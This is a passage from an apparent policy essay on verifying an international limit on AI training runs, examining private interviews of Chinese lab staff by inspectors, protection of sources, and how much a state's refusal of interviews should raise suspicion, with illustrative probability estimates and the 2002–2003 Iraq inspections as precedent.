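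Suppose 40 people could have noticed the run and each has a 5% chance of telling an inspector about it in private. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 33%. These percentages are invented, and independence is an optimistic assumption. If an intelligence officer had briefed all 40 and reminded them that their families could suffer, their answers would be correlated, and interviewing 40 people might reveal little more than interviewing four. Inspectors also couldn't rely on detecting lies. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests work for screening.

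Interviews protect a source only if they are private. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an official is in the room, and MIRI's draft allows the interviewee's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. Either arrangement would make the engineer's interview useless in variant B. An official watching through a window, unable to hear, would guard against bribery or threats, but the laboratory could still hide a microphone. MIRI's draft would also have the United States and China conduct the interviews, so a Chinese engineer might be speaking to an American official. Speaking to an international team would be easier to defend under Chinese law.

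Inspectors can still expose the source by how they follow up on the interviews. If they interview 200 people on Monday and request one cluster's logs on Tuesday, investigators can work out that the source was one of the few who knew about that cluster. As with a domestic report, requesting logs more widely or waiting several weeks would help to hide the source. But waiting lets a forbidden run continue, and in the engineer's example the laboratory passed the limit in about four weeks.

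Scheduled interviews would also miss the staff of a secret project, because China would leave both them and their building out of its declarations. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by monitoring where researchers who used to do restricted work are now employed. If 30 specialists in large training runs left DeepSeek and Alibaba within a year and none could be found for an interview, inspectors would have reason to ask where they went. A state could avoid this scrutiny by staffing the project with new graduates or relying more on AI systems to do the research.

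China might refuse the interviews altogether. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

People may refuse private interviews with weapons inspectors even when their government has no hidden stockpiles, as happened in Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council, with China voting in favour, demanded that Iraq allow inspectors to interview anyone they chose in private. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked to interview about 11 people in Baghdad, and the replies were always that the person would speak only at Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. Many governments took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but after the invasion American-led investigators found no stockpiles.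 Iraqi scientists had other reasons to want a witness, including fear that their own government would suspect them of saying too much.

A refusal to allow interviews is stronger evidence of cheating if a compliant state would rarely refuse. Suppose inspectors begin with a 10% suspicion that China is cheating. If a cheating government would refuse interviews 80% of the time, and a compliant one would refuse 40% of the time to protect its commercial and military secrets, a refusal would raise the suspicion only to about 18%. Now suppose China had accepted interviews in the treaty and hosted them for years without losing any secrets. A compliant government might then refuse only 5% of the time. Even if a cheating one refused only half the time, a refusal would raise the suspicion to about 53%. These figures are invented, but they show why inspectors should start interviews early and ask narrow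 questions.

The presumption should apply only to governments. An engineer who declines to answer may be afraid, or may doubt that the interview is private. If inspectors treated her silence as evidence against China, her employer would have a reason to pressure her to give a favorable answer.

A refusal would also leave the inspectors with grounds for suspicion but no information about where or when the suspected run took place or how much computing it used. Under MIRI's draft, they would still need China's agreement for a challenge inspection. Other governments could impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but they would have to decide without knowing whether a forbidden run had happened at all, or whether it was at a private laboratory in Hangzhou or a military site.
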